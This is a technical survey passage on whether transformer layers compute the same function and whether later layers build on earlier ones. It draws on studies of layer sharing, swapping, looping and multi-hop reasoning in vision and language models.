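A layer can be essential but easy to replace, like each of the three layers that add 1 in the earlier example. Deleting a layer therefore cannot show whether similar layers compute the same function. To test that, researchers have to replace the layer with something else and see whether the network still works.

Four kinds of experiment bear on whether two layers would add the same update to the same input, and they support different conclusions:

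| Experiment | What success shows |
|---|---|
| Put a copy of one trained layer in another's place | The two layers do the same job there, provided that deleting the layer would have done harm |
| Train a new layer to stand in for a whole group | The group's computation fits into one layer's weights |
| Train a network from scratch with one layer used repeatedly | The task does not require different layers |
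| Run a group of trained layers a second time | The group's output is still a suitable input for the group |

Only an exchange of trained layers compares the original layers directly.

### The Block-Recurrent Hypothesis

Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to determine whether similar layers compute the same function in vision transformers, in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (a "block" is a layer). Their heat maps of cosine similarity showed a few bright squares in every model, but they noted that layers can reach similar representations through different computations. They therefore hypothesized that a few distinct layers, each applied several times in a row, can perform the computation of all $L$ layers of a trained vision transformer.

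Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the network's representation of image $x$ after layer $\ell$, and let $B_j^{(n)}$ stand for $n$ applications of the shared layer $B_j$. For every $\ell$, there must be numbers of repetitions $n_1, \dots, n_k$ that add up to $\ell$ and satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_x \left\lVert f_\ell(x) - \left(B_k^{(n_k)} \circ \dots \circ B_1^{(n_1)}\right)(x) \right\rVert_F \le \varepsilon$$

with $k$ much smaller than the number of layers. The condition covers every intermediate representation because a substitute that matched only the final output could get there by a different route. The substitute must also use as much computation as the original, so it saves weights but no time. The definition sets no value for $\varepsilon$, which makes the hypothesis a matter of degree.

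### Finding the groups

To test the hypothesis, one must first decide which layers should share weights. Jacobs and colleagues take the matrix $S$ of similarities between layers and give each possible group, from layer $i$ to layer $j$, the score

$$g(i,j) = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{p=i}^{j} \sum_{q=i}^{j} S_{pq}, \qquad n = j - i + 1$$

This is the average brightness of the group's square on the heat map. The algorithm then finds the division into $k$ consecutive groups with the highest total score. Let $D(t, j)$ be the best total for dividing the first $j$ layers into $t$ groups. The last group has to start somewhere, so

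$$D(t, j) = \max_i \left[ D(t-1, i) + g(i+1, j) \right]$$

and the algorithm can build up the answer from smaller cases instead of trying every division.

Suppose four layers form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.5 between the pairs. Cutting between the pairs scores 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90, while splitting off the first layer scores 1 + 0.76 = 1.76, so the algorithm finds the pairs. If the similarity between the pairs rises to 0.85, splitting off one layer scores 1.91, so the algorithm chooses that split instead. This happens because a layer's similarity to itself is always 1, which gives a single-layer group the highest possible score. A minimum group size can prevent this.

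Jacobs and colleagues applied the method to the 12-layer version of DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer that learned from images without labels. With two groups, the method separated layers 1–7 from layers 8–12. With three, the groups were layers 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12. With four, layers 1–7 were split into 1–4 and 5–7.

A test on another vision transformer, trained to 90.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared these divisions with ten random ones. Substitutes based on the algorithm's divisions were often more accurate than the average for random divisions by over one standard deviation. The heat map therefore contains some information about which layers can share weights. But the margin is modest, since about one in six normally distributed results would exceed the average by that much by chance.

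### Training one shared layer per group

Jacobs and colleagues call the substitute network Raptor. Let $a_\ell$ be the original representation after layer $\ell$ and $\tilde a_\ell$ Raptor's version of it. Each shared layer learns from two kinds of error:

$$\text{loss} = \lambda \sum_\ell \lVert B(a_\ell) - a_{\ell+1} \rVert + (1-\lambda) \sum_\ell \lVert B(\tilde a_\ell) - a_{\ell+1} \rVert$$

The first sum measures how well the shared layer takes one step from a correct input. The second measures how well it continues from its own earlier output, including its errors, as it must when Raptor runs alone. Training starts with equal weight on both sums and soon drops the first. Each shared layer first trains separately, then all of them train together on the whole sequence.

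The shared layer also receives its step number, which a small added network turns into roughly 2,300 factors that scale the layer's attention output, MLP output and final result. For comparison, the layer has about 7 million weights.

With three shared layers, each part of the procedure improved accuracy on ImageNet:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single steps from correct inputs only | 3.9% |
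| Adding steps from Raptor's own outputs | 72.7% |
| Adding the step number | 75.2% |
| Adding weight on the class token, which summarises the image | 76.7% |
| Adding joint training of all shared layers | 82.4% |
| Adding retraining of the final classifier | 83.0% |

They then compared Raptor with DINOv2 on classification, segmentation (labelling every part of an image) and depth estimation (judging how far away each part is), training only a simple linear readout for each network. ViT-B is the original, and ViT-S is a DINOv2 model half as wide.

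| Network | Distinct layers | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor | 2 | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor | 3 | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor | 4 | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 12 | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 12 | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

With two shared layers, Raptor kept 96% of the original's classification accuracy but only 83% of its segmentation score. With three, it kept 98% and 91%. Three layers of ViT-B have as many weights as the twelve narrower layers of ViT-S, about 21 million. Raptor classified images better than ViT-S but did worse at segmentation and depth, although it uses about four times as much computation. Segmentation and depth both need an accurate vector for every part of the image, so the shared layers evidently preserve the summary of an image better than its details. The extra weight on the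 class token in training probably contributes to this.

### Swapping the original layers

Raptor's layers are new, so its accuracy is indirect evidence about DINOv2's layers. Jacobs and colleagues also tested those layers directly by replacing one, two or three of them with copies of other layers from the same trained model, without retraining. The model remained accurate when the copies came from the same group as the layers they replaced, but its accuracy collapsed when they came from a different group.

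This is the best evidence in the study that similar layers compute similar functions. However, layers in the same group are also closer together. With the boundary after layer 7, two layers in the same group are about 2.5 places apart on average, and two layers in different groups are six places apart. If any layer can replace a nearby layer but not a distant one, the experiment would give the same result even if the boundary made no difference. A fairer test would compare pairs at equal distances, such as layers 6 and 7 with layers 7 and 8. It would also help to test the network with the same layers removed and not replaced, because a copied layer may succeed by doing little harm rather than by computing what the missing layer computed.

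### What a trained substitute can hide

A single shared layer, applied repeatedly, can reproduce the outputs of several layers that compute different functions. Suppose a network's state is two numbers, $(a, b)$, and starts at (0, 0). The first layer adds 1 to $a$ and the second adds 1 to $b$, so the state becomes (1, 0) and then (1, 1). A shared layer could follow the rule "if $a$ is 0, add 1 to $a$; otherwise add 1 to $b$". Applied twice, it reproduces both states. The original layers still do different things, so replacing the first with a copy of the second would give a final state of (0, 2) instead of (1, 1).

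Raptor's shared layers could work this way, applying different rules at different depths, because they receive the step number and the representation changes from step to step even without it. The step number seems to matter little, since adding it raised accuracy by only 2.5 points. However, Jacobs and colleagues measured this before the joint training, so its contribution to the final 83.0% could be different.

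The 3.9% accuracy after training on single steps is another reason for caution. If one layer could copy each original step almost perfectly, training it on correct inputs should have been enough. But small errors could also explain the low accuracy, because they can grow quickly. If every step adds an error of 1% of the vector's length and enlarges the existing error by half, the error after twelve steps is more than two and a half times the vector's length. Raptor works only because it also learned to compensate for its own errors, so its layers need not closely match any original layer.

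Untrained networks give the clearest evidence that a good fit does not imply shared function. Raptor reproduced the representations of an untrained vision transformer better than those of a trained one, even though an untrained network's layers have independent random weights and so have not learned a common computation. Random layers may just be easy to imitate. When Jacobs and colleagues let one network overfit its training images, Raptor reproduced it well until the overfitting began and then did worse, especially on the class token. They take this as a sign that recurrence is typical of well-regularised networks, but an overfitted network may instead be harder to reproduce because it computes something more complicated.

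Training can make layers more alike in function, however. Under stochastic depth, a training method that skips layers at random, a layer often receives its input from a layer further back than usual. It therefore has to work on a wider range of inputs. Jacobs and colleagues trained small vision transformers with different skipping rates and found that higher rates led to more similar layers, a better fit by Raptor and higher accuracy. (They left out the three highest rates, at which training went wrong.)

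Jacobs and colleagues also measured angular speed, the angle between a token's vectors before and after a layer. In the largest DINOv2 model, the speed was fairly steady within each group of layers and changed abruptly at the boundaries, and the class token turned sharply near the end. They interpret this as a change from one update rule to another. But the speed changes match the boundaries partly because of the method, since the algorithm chose the boundaries from cosine similarities and angular speed is a function of the cosine between neighbouring layers. Steady speed also does not show that the layers turn the vector in the same way.

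The computation of DINOv2's first seven layers fits approximately into the weights of one layer, which would be surprising if each of the seven did something complicated and unrelated to the rest. This result is better evidence about how complex the computation is than about whether the original layers compute the same function. Only the layer swaps suggest that the original layers are interchangeable.

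### Vision transformers with a single layer

A network trained from the start with one repeated layer has no original layers to imitate. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) replaced all the layers of a vision transformer with repeated applications of one layer. They trained it from scratch on ImageNet with the same procedure and the same amount of computation as an ordinary network. In the main experiments, the layer received no step number.

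| Width | Steps | Accuracy, separate layers | Accuracy, one layer | Weights, separate layers | Weights, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 12 | 78.2% | 68.1% | 22.0 million | 2.5 million |
| 768 | 12 | 78.9% | 77.9% | 86.6 million | 8.6 million |
| 1,024 | 24 | 80.8% | 80.5% | 304.3 million | 14.6 million |

The two wider networks lost 1.0 and 0.3 percentage points, while the narrow one lost 10. Widening the narrow network closed the gap, but adding steps or attention heads did not. Greater width may help because a wide layer has room for several computations and can use different ones at different steps.

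Extra weights add little accuracy under this training procedure, which makes the comparison more favorable to the single layer. Going from 22 million to 86.6 million weights raised the ordinary network's accuracy by only 0.7 points. Sharing weights might lower accuracy more on a task that requires storing many facts, such as predicting text from all over the web.

The single layer nevertheless went through distinct stages. Byra and colleagues applied the classifier after every step of the 768-wide network. Accuracy stayed low for about six steps and then rose sharply. The layer's attention located the main object best around the middle of the sequence, then became worse at this while classification was still improving. The researchers also searched for images that strongly activate particular neurons, and found that the same neuron responded most strongly to simple textures at early steps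 and to more structured patterns at later ones.

These stages come from changes in the representation that the layer receives. They cannot come from differences between layers, because every step uses the same weights. A network can therefore repeat a single function and still build features in stages, so evidence of stages does not count against the view that layers compute the same function. Two layers with the same weights may also play different roles because they receive different inputs.

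### Can similarity identify a substitute?

A direct way to study interchangeability is to measure how much of the damage from removing one component another can undo. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, did this for attention heads, the parallel parts of a layer's attention. They call the measure conditional functional substitutability. Let $D_i$ be the change in the model's output when head $i$ is missing. The experimenter then turns another head $j$ in the same layer up or down by a factor $\alpha$ to bring the output as close as possible to the original. If $D_{i \to j}(\alpha)$ is the change that remains, the score is

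$$S_{i \to j} = 1 - \frac{\min_\alpha D_{i \to j}(\alpha)}{D_i}$$

A score of 1 means that adjusting head $j$ undoes all of the change in output caused by removing head $i$, and 0 means that it undoes none. For example, if removing head $i$ changes the output by 0.010 and adjusting head $j$ reduces that change to 0.006, the score is 0.4.

They calculated the score for five candidate substitutes per vision transformer head, then ranked the same candidates by ordinary measures. The average rank correlation with the score was 0.01 for the cosine between the heads' outputs, 0.02 for the similarity of their attention patterns and −0.01 for the similarity of their weights. Taylor importance, an estimate of how much a head affects the loss, had a higher correlation of 0.24. The best candidate for each image, with its strength tuned, repaired 37% of the damage on average. Candidates chosen at random,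 by distance or by importance repaired 20% to 26% with the same tuning.

One can see why similarity fails here by looking at small changes. Let $c_i$ and $c_j$ be what the two heads add to the residual stream, with $J$ again standing for the derivatives of everything downstream. Removing head $i$ shifts the output by about $-Jc_i$, and adjusting head $j$ adds some multiple of $Jc_j$. The best adjustment then gives approximately

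$$S_{i \to j} \approx \cos^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $Jc_i$ and $Jc_j$, measured in a way that suits the model's output. The ordinary cosine compares $c_i$ with $c_j$ before $J$ has acted on them. It also has a sign, while $\cos^2\theta$ does not. A head whose output is exactly opposite to the missing one could repair the damage perfectly by being weaker, yet cosine similarity would rank it last. Some of the near-zero correlation may come from this.

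The best substitute for a head also varied from image to image. The most common one was best on only 31% of 32 images, and picking one of the five candidates at random for each image would give around 30%. However, the best substitute stayed the same 83% of the time after a slight change of colour, so the variation was not just noise. Whether two heads are interchangeable therefore depends on the input.

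These results make similarity weaker evidence of shared function, but they do not contradict the swaps in DINOv2. Chen and colleagues compared heads within one layer, which all receive the same input, and did not exchange layers at different depths. Their test of similarity measures used only 12 images and 861 combinations of image, layer and head. This sample is large enough to rule out a strong average correlation in this model, but it does not show how common the pattern is across models.

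### Transformer layers as painters

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known substitution experiments on language models in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They compare the middle layers to painters who pass a canvas along a line. Each painter can work on a canvas in almost any state, but one may specialise in birds and another in wheels. To test the comparison, they rearranged the middle layers of Llama-2-7B without retraining it and left the first and last layers in place. They scored the results on five benchmarks, with 0 for guessing and 1 for the intact model's performance.

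Ordered from least to most damage in the median score, the changes were:

1. Run the middle layers in parallel on the same input, average their outputs, and feed the average back in, three times in all.
2. Run the middle layers in random order.
3. Run them in reverse order.
4. Run them in parallel once.
5. Skip them.
6. Replace them all with copies of the centre layer.

BERT-Large also did best with repeated parallel runs and worst with copies of the centre layer. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama-2-7B, while Pythia-6.9B was more sensitive to changes in layer order.

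Tolerance for shuffling does not by itself show that layers compute the same function. Exchanging identical layers has no effect, but neither does reordering layers that write unrelated information into separate directions, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The adjacent swaps of Lad and colleagues are ambiguous for the same reason. Replacing middle layers with copies of the centre layer distinguishes the two possibilities. If the middle layers were interchangeable, the copies should have worked as well as the originals. Instead, the model scored lower than when the layers were skipped, and its score quickly fell to the level of guessing as Sun and colleagues replaced more layers. They conclude that the middle layers share a way of representing information but perform different functions.

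The conclusion is probably right, but the experiment exaggerates the difference between layers. Many copies of a layer may push the representation repeatedly in one direction, which in the example of twenty updates moved the vector much further than varied updates did. Sun and colleagues saw this kind of drift when they repeated the centre layer a few times in a row. The representations moved away from one another, whereas skipping the same layers preserved the usual pattern of similarity. A layer could therefore replace its neighbour fairly well once but work very badly when repeated many times. Ensemble averaging would also fail if one layer were repeated, because the copies would all make the same error and the errors would not cancel. The swaps in DINOv2 replaced at most three layers, so the two studies do not directly conflict.

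*Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) reports that language models still worked when pairs of neighbouring layers ran in parallel, but that groups of three worked less well. Shuffling the early layers or the last two raised perplexity a lot, so any layers that compute similar functions are in the middle of the network.

### Running the middle layers again

Other researchers keep every layer and run some of them more than once. If a group of layers repeats one kind of refinement, another pass might refine the representation further. For the extra pass to work, the group's output must resemble the input the group normally receives, which is likely when the representations entering and leaving the group are very similar. Ten quite different layers could meet this condition, so the layers in the group don't have to be alike.

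Repeating layers in trained models has produced mixed results. Sun and colleagues also repeated layers of Llama-2-7B two and three times, and the modified model always scored below the original. However, *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports modest but consistent gains on several benchmarks from looping a chosen range of layers in models with frozen weights. Its method blends successive states to keep the representation from drifting, which may explain part of the difference.

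The most prominent success with repeating layers is RYS-XLarge, named after "Repeat Your Self", which runs a block of its middle layers twice. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes how the model, with no changes to its weights, took first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models on six benchmarks. This shows that a second pass can help, but one model's result doesn't show how often other repetitions would fail.

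The blog post *Similarity of neural networks representations* (2026) predicts that Ng's repetition makes the representations in that run depart four times as far from the plateau of high cosine similarity. This would follow if the second pass added the same total update as the first. For short updates, one minus the cosine grows with the square of the update's length, so doubling the length quadruples the departure. The same reasoning suggests why a second pass may be safe when a dozen passes are not.

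How a model was trained affects whether repeating its layers helps. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) studied models that gained layers during training. Repeating their middle layers at test time consistently improved results on reasoning tasks. Another experiment added a loop only in the last phase of training. Of the six groups of four layers tried, layers 8–11 and 12–15 were consistently among the best to loop.

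The middle layers are not always the best ones to duplicate. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, duplicated only the attention part of layers. Running it once or twice more in the initial layers often improved performance significantly, with or without further training. This is surprising, because language models are usually most sensitive to changes in their first layers. However, repeating attention without the MLP may disturb the representation less than repeating a whole layer would.

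The most direct test of whether the edges of aligned groups matter for looping comes from a vision encoder, the part of a vision-language model that processes images. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Loop to Look Better*, used CKA to find groups of similar layers in the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They then trained versions of the model that loop over different runs of 14 layers, up to four times. The scores are averages over three benchmarks:

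| Looped layers | Position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 | Inside one group | 68.5 |
| 3–16 | Early to middle | 67.8 |
| 0–13 | Early | 67.2 |
| None | | 64.1 |
| 14–27 | Across a group boundary | 63.2 |

Moving the loop by only three layers, so that it crossed a boundary, lowered performance by 5.3 points and left the model slightly worse than one without a loop. All the loops have the same length, so distance can't explain this drop, though it might explain the effect of the swaps in DINOv2. Ye and colleagues suggest that a loop across a boundary mixes layers with different roles. But the mismatch between the loop's output and its input could cause the drop by itself, even if the layers inside each group also had different roles. Only one of the loops crossed a strong boundary, and all the models had further training and received the number of the current pass. The result is good evidence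 that group boundaries matter for reusing layers, but it doesn't show whether the layers between two boundaries compute the same function.

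## Whether later layers build on the results of earlier ones

To complete the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to work out that the state is Texas before it can look up the capital. Each step is called a hop. If the model takes both hops before it writes anything, one layer must put "Texas" into the residual stream and a later layer must use it, because a layer can read only what earlier layers have produced. Using an earlier layer's result in this way is called composition. Looking up the ages of two people doesn't require composition, since one layer could do both at once.

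If models compose, meaning that later layers build on the results of earlier ones, then skipping an early layer should change what later layers compute, and problems with more steps should use more depth. A change in a later layer's update is only weak evidence of composition on its own, because the update would also change if the layer were just correcting a running estimate. The angles that Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues measured were evidence against composition across the whole network, but angles cannot show what information a layer uses.

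### A change halfway through the network

Csordás, Manning and Potts tested both predictions in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ran most of their tests on ten problems from GSM8K. They chose mathematics because removing layers reduces performance there the most.

They first measured the length of each update relative to the vector entering the layer. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network and fell sharply near the middle, especially for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers.

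They also measured the cosine between each update and the incoming vector. They interpret a cosine near zero as the layer adding a new feature, a negative cosine as erasing an existing one, and a positive cosine as strengthening what is already there. The cosine was near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive for a while, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It switched back to positive around the middle, at about the depth where the updates became shorter.

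Csordás and colleagues point out that if a layer erases one feature and writes another, the cosine reflects only the erasure. A layer with a positive cosine can likewise write new features that the cosine doesn't reflect. The measurements therefore show that something changes halfway through the model, but not whether composition stops there.

### Skipping one layer and watching the others

To find out, they ran each prompt twice, the second time without layer $s$. For every later layer $l$, they compared its update in the intact run, $u_l$, with its update in the altered run, $\bar{u}_l$:

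$$E(s,l) = \max \frac{\lVert u_l - \bar{u}_l \rVert}{\lVert u_l \rVert}$$

A score of 0 means that layer $l$ made exactly the same update without layer $s$. A score of 1 means that the change in its update was as long as the update itself. The maximum runs over all tokens and prompts, because a model may need a deep computation at only a few tokens.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the updates of many later layers. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, but changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping one in the first half. The late layers therefore seem to do important work largely independently of each other. This is probably partly because their updates are small, so each one changes the next layer's input only slightly. But these small updates had a large effect on the output, so the layers that followed could presumably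 have responded to them too.

In a stricter version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only up to a randomly chosen token and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. If a layer computes an intermediate result that the model reuses later in the text, this test should detect it. Layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on the later tokens, apart from a few at the top. Some decline toward the top is unavoidable, because layer 79's output at one token can reach later tokens only through the attention in layer 80. But that doesn't explain a drop near the middle, where dozens of layers could still use the result.

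Logit lens results support this, since provisional predictions began to converge on the final one at about the depth where the effect on future tokens faded. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token, which is close to what Lad and colleagues call prediction ensembling.

Smaller and larger Llama models gave similar results, as did Qwen 3 8B and 14B, though less clearly. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers hardly built on one another's results from previous tokens. Around layer 40, the model began to combine what these layers had accumulated, and a single layer moved most of it. The halfway point is therefore specific to certain models, and composition can start late.

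Even in Llama, some pairs of layers were clearly linked. The researchers removed one layer's update from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread any further. When they looked only at the effects on future tokens, a few pairs stood out, and the layers in these pairs were not always close together. This fits known two-step mechanisms such as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

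### Do more steps use more depth?

Csordás and colleagues summarised how deep a computation goes in a depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l \, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Here $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on future tokens, averaged over all later layers. The score is higher when the model relies more on its later layers. They calculated it for 20 problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and for 20 questions at each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of factual questions with up to four hops. The score did not rise with difficulty or the number of hops in any of the Llama or Qwen 3 models they tested.

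This is decent evidence against a large shift towards later layers, but the score could easily miss a small circuit. Suppose skipping layer 40 normally changes each of the 40 layers above it by 0.2. On a harder problem, one of those layers also depends on layer 40's result, so skipping layer 40 changes it by 1.0. The average rises only from 0.20 to 0.22. Twenty problems per level would probably be too few to detect a difference that small.

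They also erased one token at a time, replacing its vector at a given layer with an average vector, to see up to which layer the model needed it. If a model worked through an arithmetic problem step by step, the numbers for later steps should stay important until deeper layers. Instead, every number mattered until about the middle of the network. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, though the second half of the network again showed no sign of useful computation. This test can miss later steps, because once attention has copied a number to the final token, erasing the original has no effect, even if the model still has several steps to compute at the final token.

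### What extra layers are for

Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models performed better across 132 base models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, even after they controlled for width. To see whether the extra layers do something new, they compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's representation from the small model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as a third of the way through each model. They infer that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers.

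The diagonal makes it unlikely that the 14B model completes the small model's computation in its early layers and uses the later ones for something else. But the same diagonal would appear if both models went through the same stages and the larger one composed more within each stage. The maps minimise error over the whole vector, so they could fit well and still miss a small update containing a new result. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

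Language models may leave their second half out of composition because they are trained on ordinary text. Csordás and colleagues trained networks with 244 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic, using both standard transformers and MoEUTs, which reuse the same layers several times. Some networks learned to predict both the questions and the answers, and others only the answers. According to the main text, all of these networks used more depth for deeper steps. According to the captions to the individual examples, however, the standard transformer trained on both questions and answers left its second half idle, much as the language models do. Training on answers alone made it use far more of its layers, and the MoEUT used more of its layers with either kind of training.

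These conclusions come from inspecting four examples by eye. Using more depth also did not always bring better results. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, the MoEUT trained on questions and answers got 36% right, compared with 41% for the standard transformer. With training on answers alone, the MoEUT got 63% and the standard transformer 48%. Fine-tuning an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the same kind of arithmetic hardly changed how it used its depth.

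### Two hops in one pass

The best evidence for composition comes from questions like the one about Dallas. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to find John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then Yoko Ono. The study excluded questions that a model could answer without the song title or without the word "performer", since those don't require two hops.

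They read each representation by inserting it into another prompt that led the model to describe what the representation stood for. They looked for the bridge entity at the last token of the song title and for the answer at the last token of the prompt. For each, the table gives the average layer at which it first appeared, counting only correctly answered questions in which the method found it.

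| Model | Layers | Bridge entity | Answer | Answer, as share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 51% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 38% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 44% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 38% |

The right order doesn't prove that the model used the bridge entity to reach the answer, so Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from the title to the last token, seven layers at a time. In 78% to 97% of the correctly answered questions, this test or one of two others detected important information passing between the two positions.

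They then turned to questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts. If the first hop finishes too late, the remaining layers may not contain the knowledge needed for the second. To test this, they took a representation from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and let the model continue. This produced the right answer for at least one pair of layers in 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. This count is optimistic, because a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs and one success was enough. Still, the result suggests that some models fail because they run out of suitable layers.

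*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) tested more directly whether the model uses the intermediate answer. It used a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku in which 30 million features, many with a recognisable meaning, replace the MLP neurons. A diagram called an attribution graph then showed which features drive which others on a particular prompt. For the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

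The graph describes a substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. The researchers therefore intervened in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. Replacing the Texas features with California features made the model answer "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer, although the graph also contained such a direct link alongside the two-step route.

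*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a similar result in vision-language models, using 40 questions that ask for the capital of the country whose flag is pictured. Changing the model's internal representation of the country could redirect the final answer, and also changing its representation of the capital did so more reliably.

Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from that quarter. Their work establishes that a production model can compose two facts in a single pass, but not how often models do so.

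### Composition in the first half

The two-hop results and the layer-skipping results conflict less than they seem to, because both are compatible with a network that builds on earlier results in its first half and uses its second half to turn the outcome into a prediction. In every model in the table, the answer first appears at about the middle of the network or earlier. Llama 3 70B completes both hops, on average, before layer 31 of 80. In the closely related Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that layers stop building on each other around the middle.

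Another measurement by Biran and colleagues supports this. They recorded when an MLP's update first favoured the predicted token above all others. In Llama 3 70B, this happened at layer 68 on average, long after the answer could be read from the residual stream.

The two hops in Llama 3 70B are on average fewer than four layers apart, and Csordás and colleagues found that neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 70B all have very high cosine similarity, often close to 1. One layer can evidently build on another's result while their representations remain nearly the same, a possibility the twenty-update example left open. This may also happen within aligned groups, but neither study checked whether the two hops fall inside one bright square.

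### Longer chains

If a few layers can handle two hops, a deep model should have room for several more. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) shows that training can produce these longer chains. In models trained on questions with up to four hops, interventions showed that shallower layers handled the earlier hops and deeper layers the later ones.

Models trained on ordinary text show a less consistent order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the decoding method from the two-hop work to MQuAKE. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as expected. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, however, the final answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity appeared at the subject's token at layer 5.6. This doesn't fit a strict chain, in which the first bridge entity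 would have to appear before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention picks out the relevant one.

An answer that appears this early may also be a lucky guess. The wording of a long question can narrow the options, for instance by asking for a language or a capital city. The analysis included only questions for which the model answered both the whole chain and each individual hop correctly, but this doesn't rule out guessing. Either way, a correct answer to a four-hop question doesn't prove that the model took four steps.

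Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, designed questions that are harder to guess, such as which element's atomic number equals the number of representatives that Colorado has in the US House. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro managed 60% and 34%. No model tested did much better than chance on four hops. (Gemini's written reasoning can't be switched off, so there is a small chance that some of it went undetected.)

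A shortage of layers can't fully explain the failures. Gemini's score on three-hop questions rose from 18% to 34% when the prompt continued with the numbers from 1 to 300. This filler gives the model more tokens over which to compute but no more layers, so the longest possible chain of steps stays the same. Claude Opus 4.5 could also follow four hops more than 75% of the time when the prompt listed all the necessary facts and repeated the problem. Part of the difficulty seems to be recalling a fact from the weights at the right point in the chain.

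In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why a model can learn two facts and still fail to combine them. They trained a small eight-layer transformer on many invented facts and on two-hop questions built from some of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already served as a second hop in training, but it always failed if that fact had appeared only on its own.

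The network had identified the bridge entity by layer 5. Zhang and colleagues replaced that layer's representation of the entity with one of the same entity taken from a different fact. Late in training, the network still gave the right answer after this swap, but not when they replaced the representation with noise. So the upper layers did use the intermediate result. But because the lower layers already look up single facts, the upper layers only have to convert the result into an output, and they never learn to look those facts up themselves. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) had suggested a similar cause, that a model stores the bridge entity in a form suited to being an output rather than the input for another lookup.

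Once the top four layers shared their weights with the bottom four, the network could handle every kind of two-hop question. The later layers could build on the earlier ones because both computed the same functions.

### Reasoning models, agents and harder tasks

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, asked whether model size, reasoning training or task difficulty changes how much of its depth a model uses. They define "effective depth" as the layer at which the cosine between the layer's update and the residual stream turns from negative to positive, or as the layer at which the logit lens prediction comes reasonably close to the final one. Gahtan and Galil use the same name for an unrelated number. Hu, Zhou and Zhang tested twelve Qwen 2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers, including versions trained to reason at length.

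Larger models had a greater effective depth, but this remained a roughly constant share of their total layers. Reasoning training did not increase effective depth. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) applied nearly the same measures to newer open models working as agents. The table gives effective depth as a percentage of all layers, with the logit lens threshold set at half the maximum divergence from the final prediction.

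| Model | Task | By cosine | By logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Competition mathematics | 69% | 92% |
| The 32B model trained to reason | Competition mathematics | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Writing code | 42% | 92% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Writing code | 42% | 92% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Writing code | 74% | 70% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Research | 28% | 67% |

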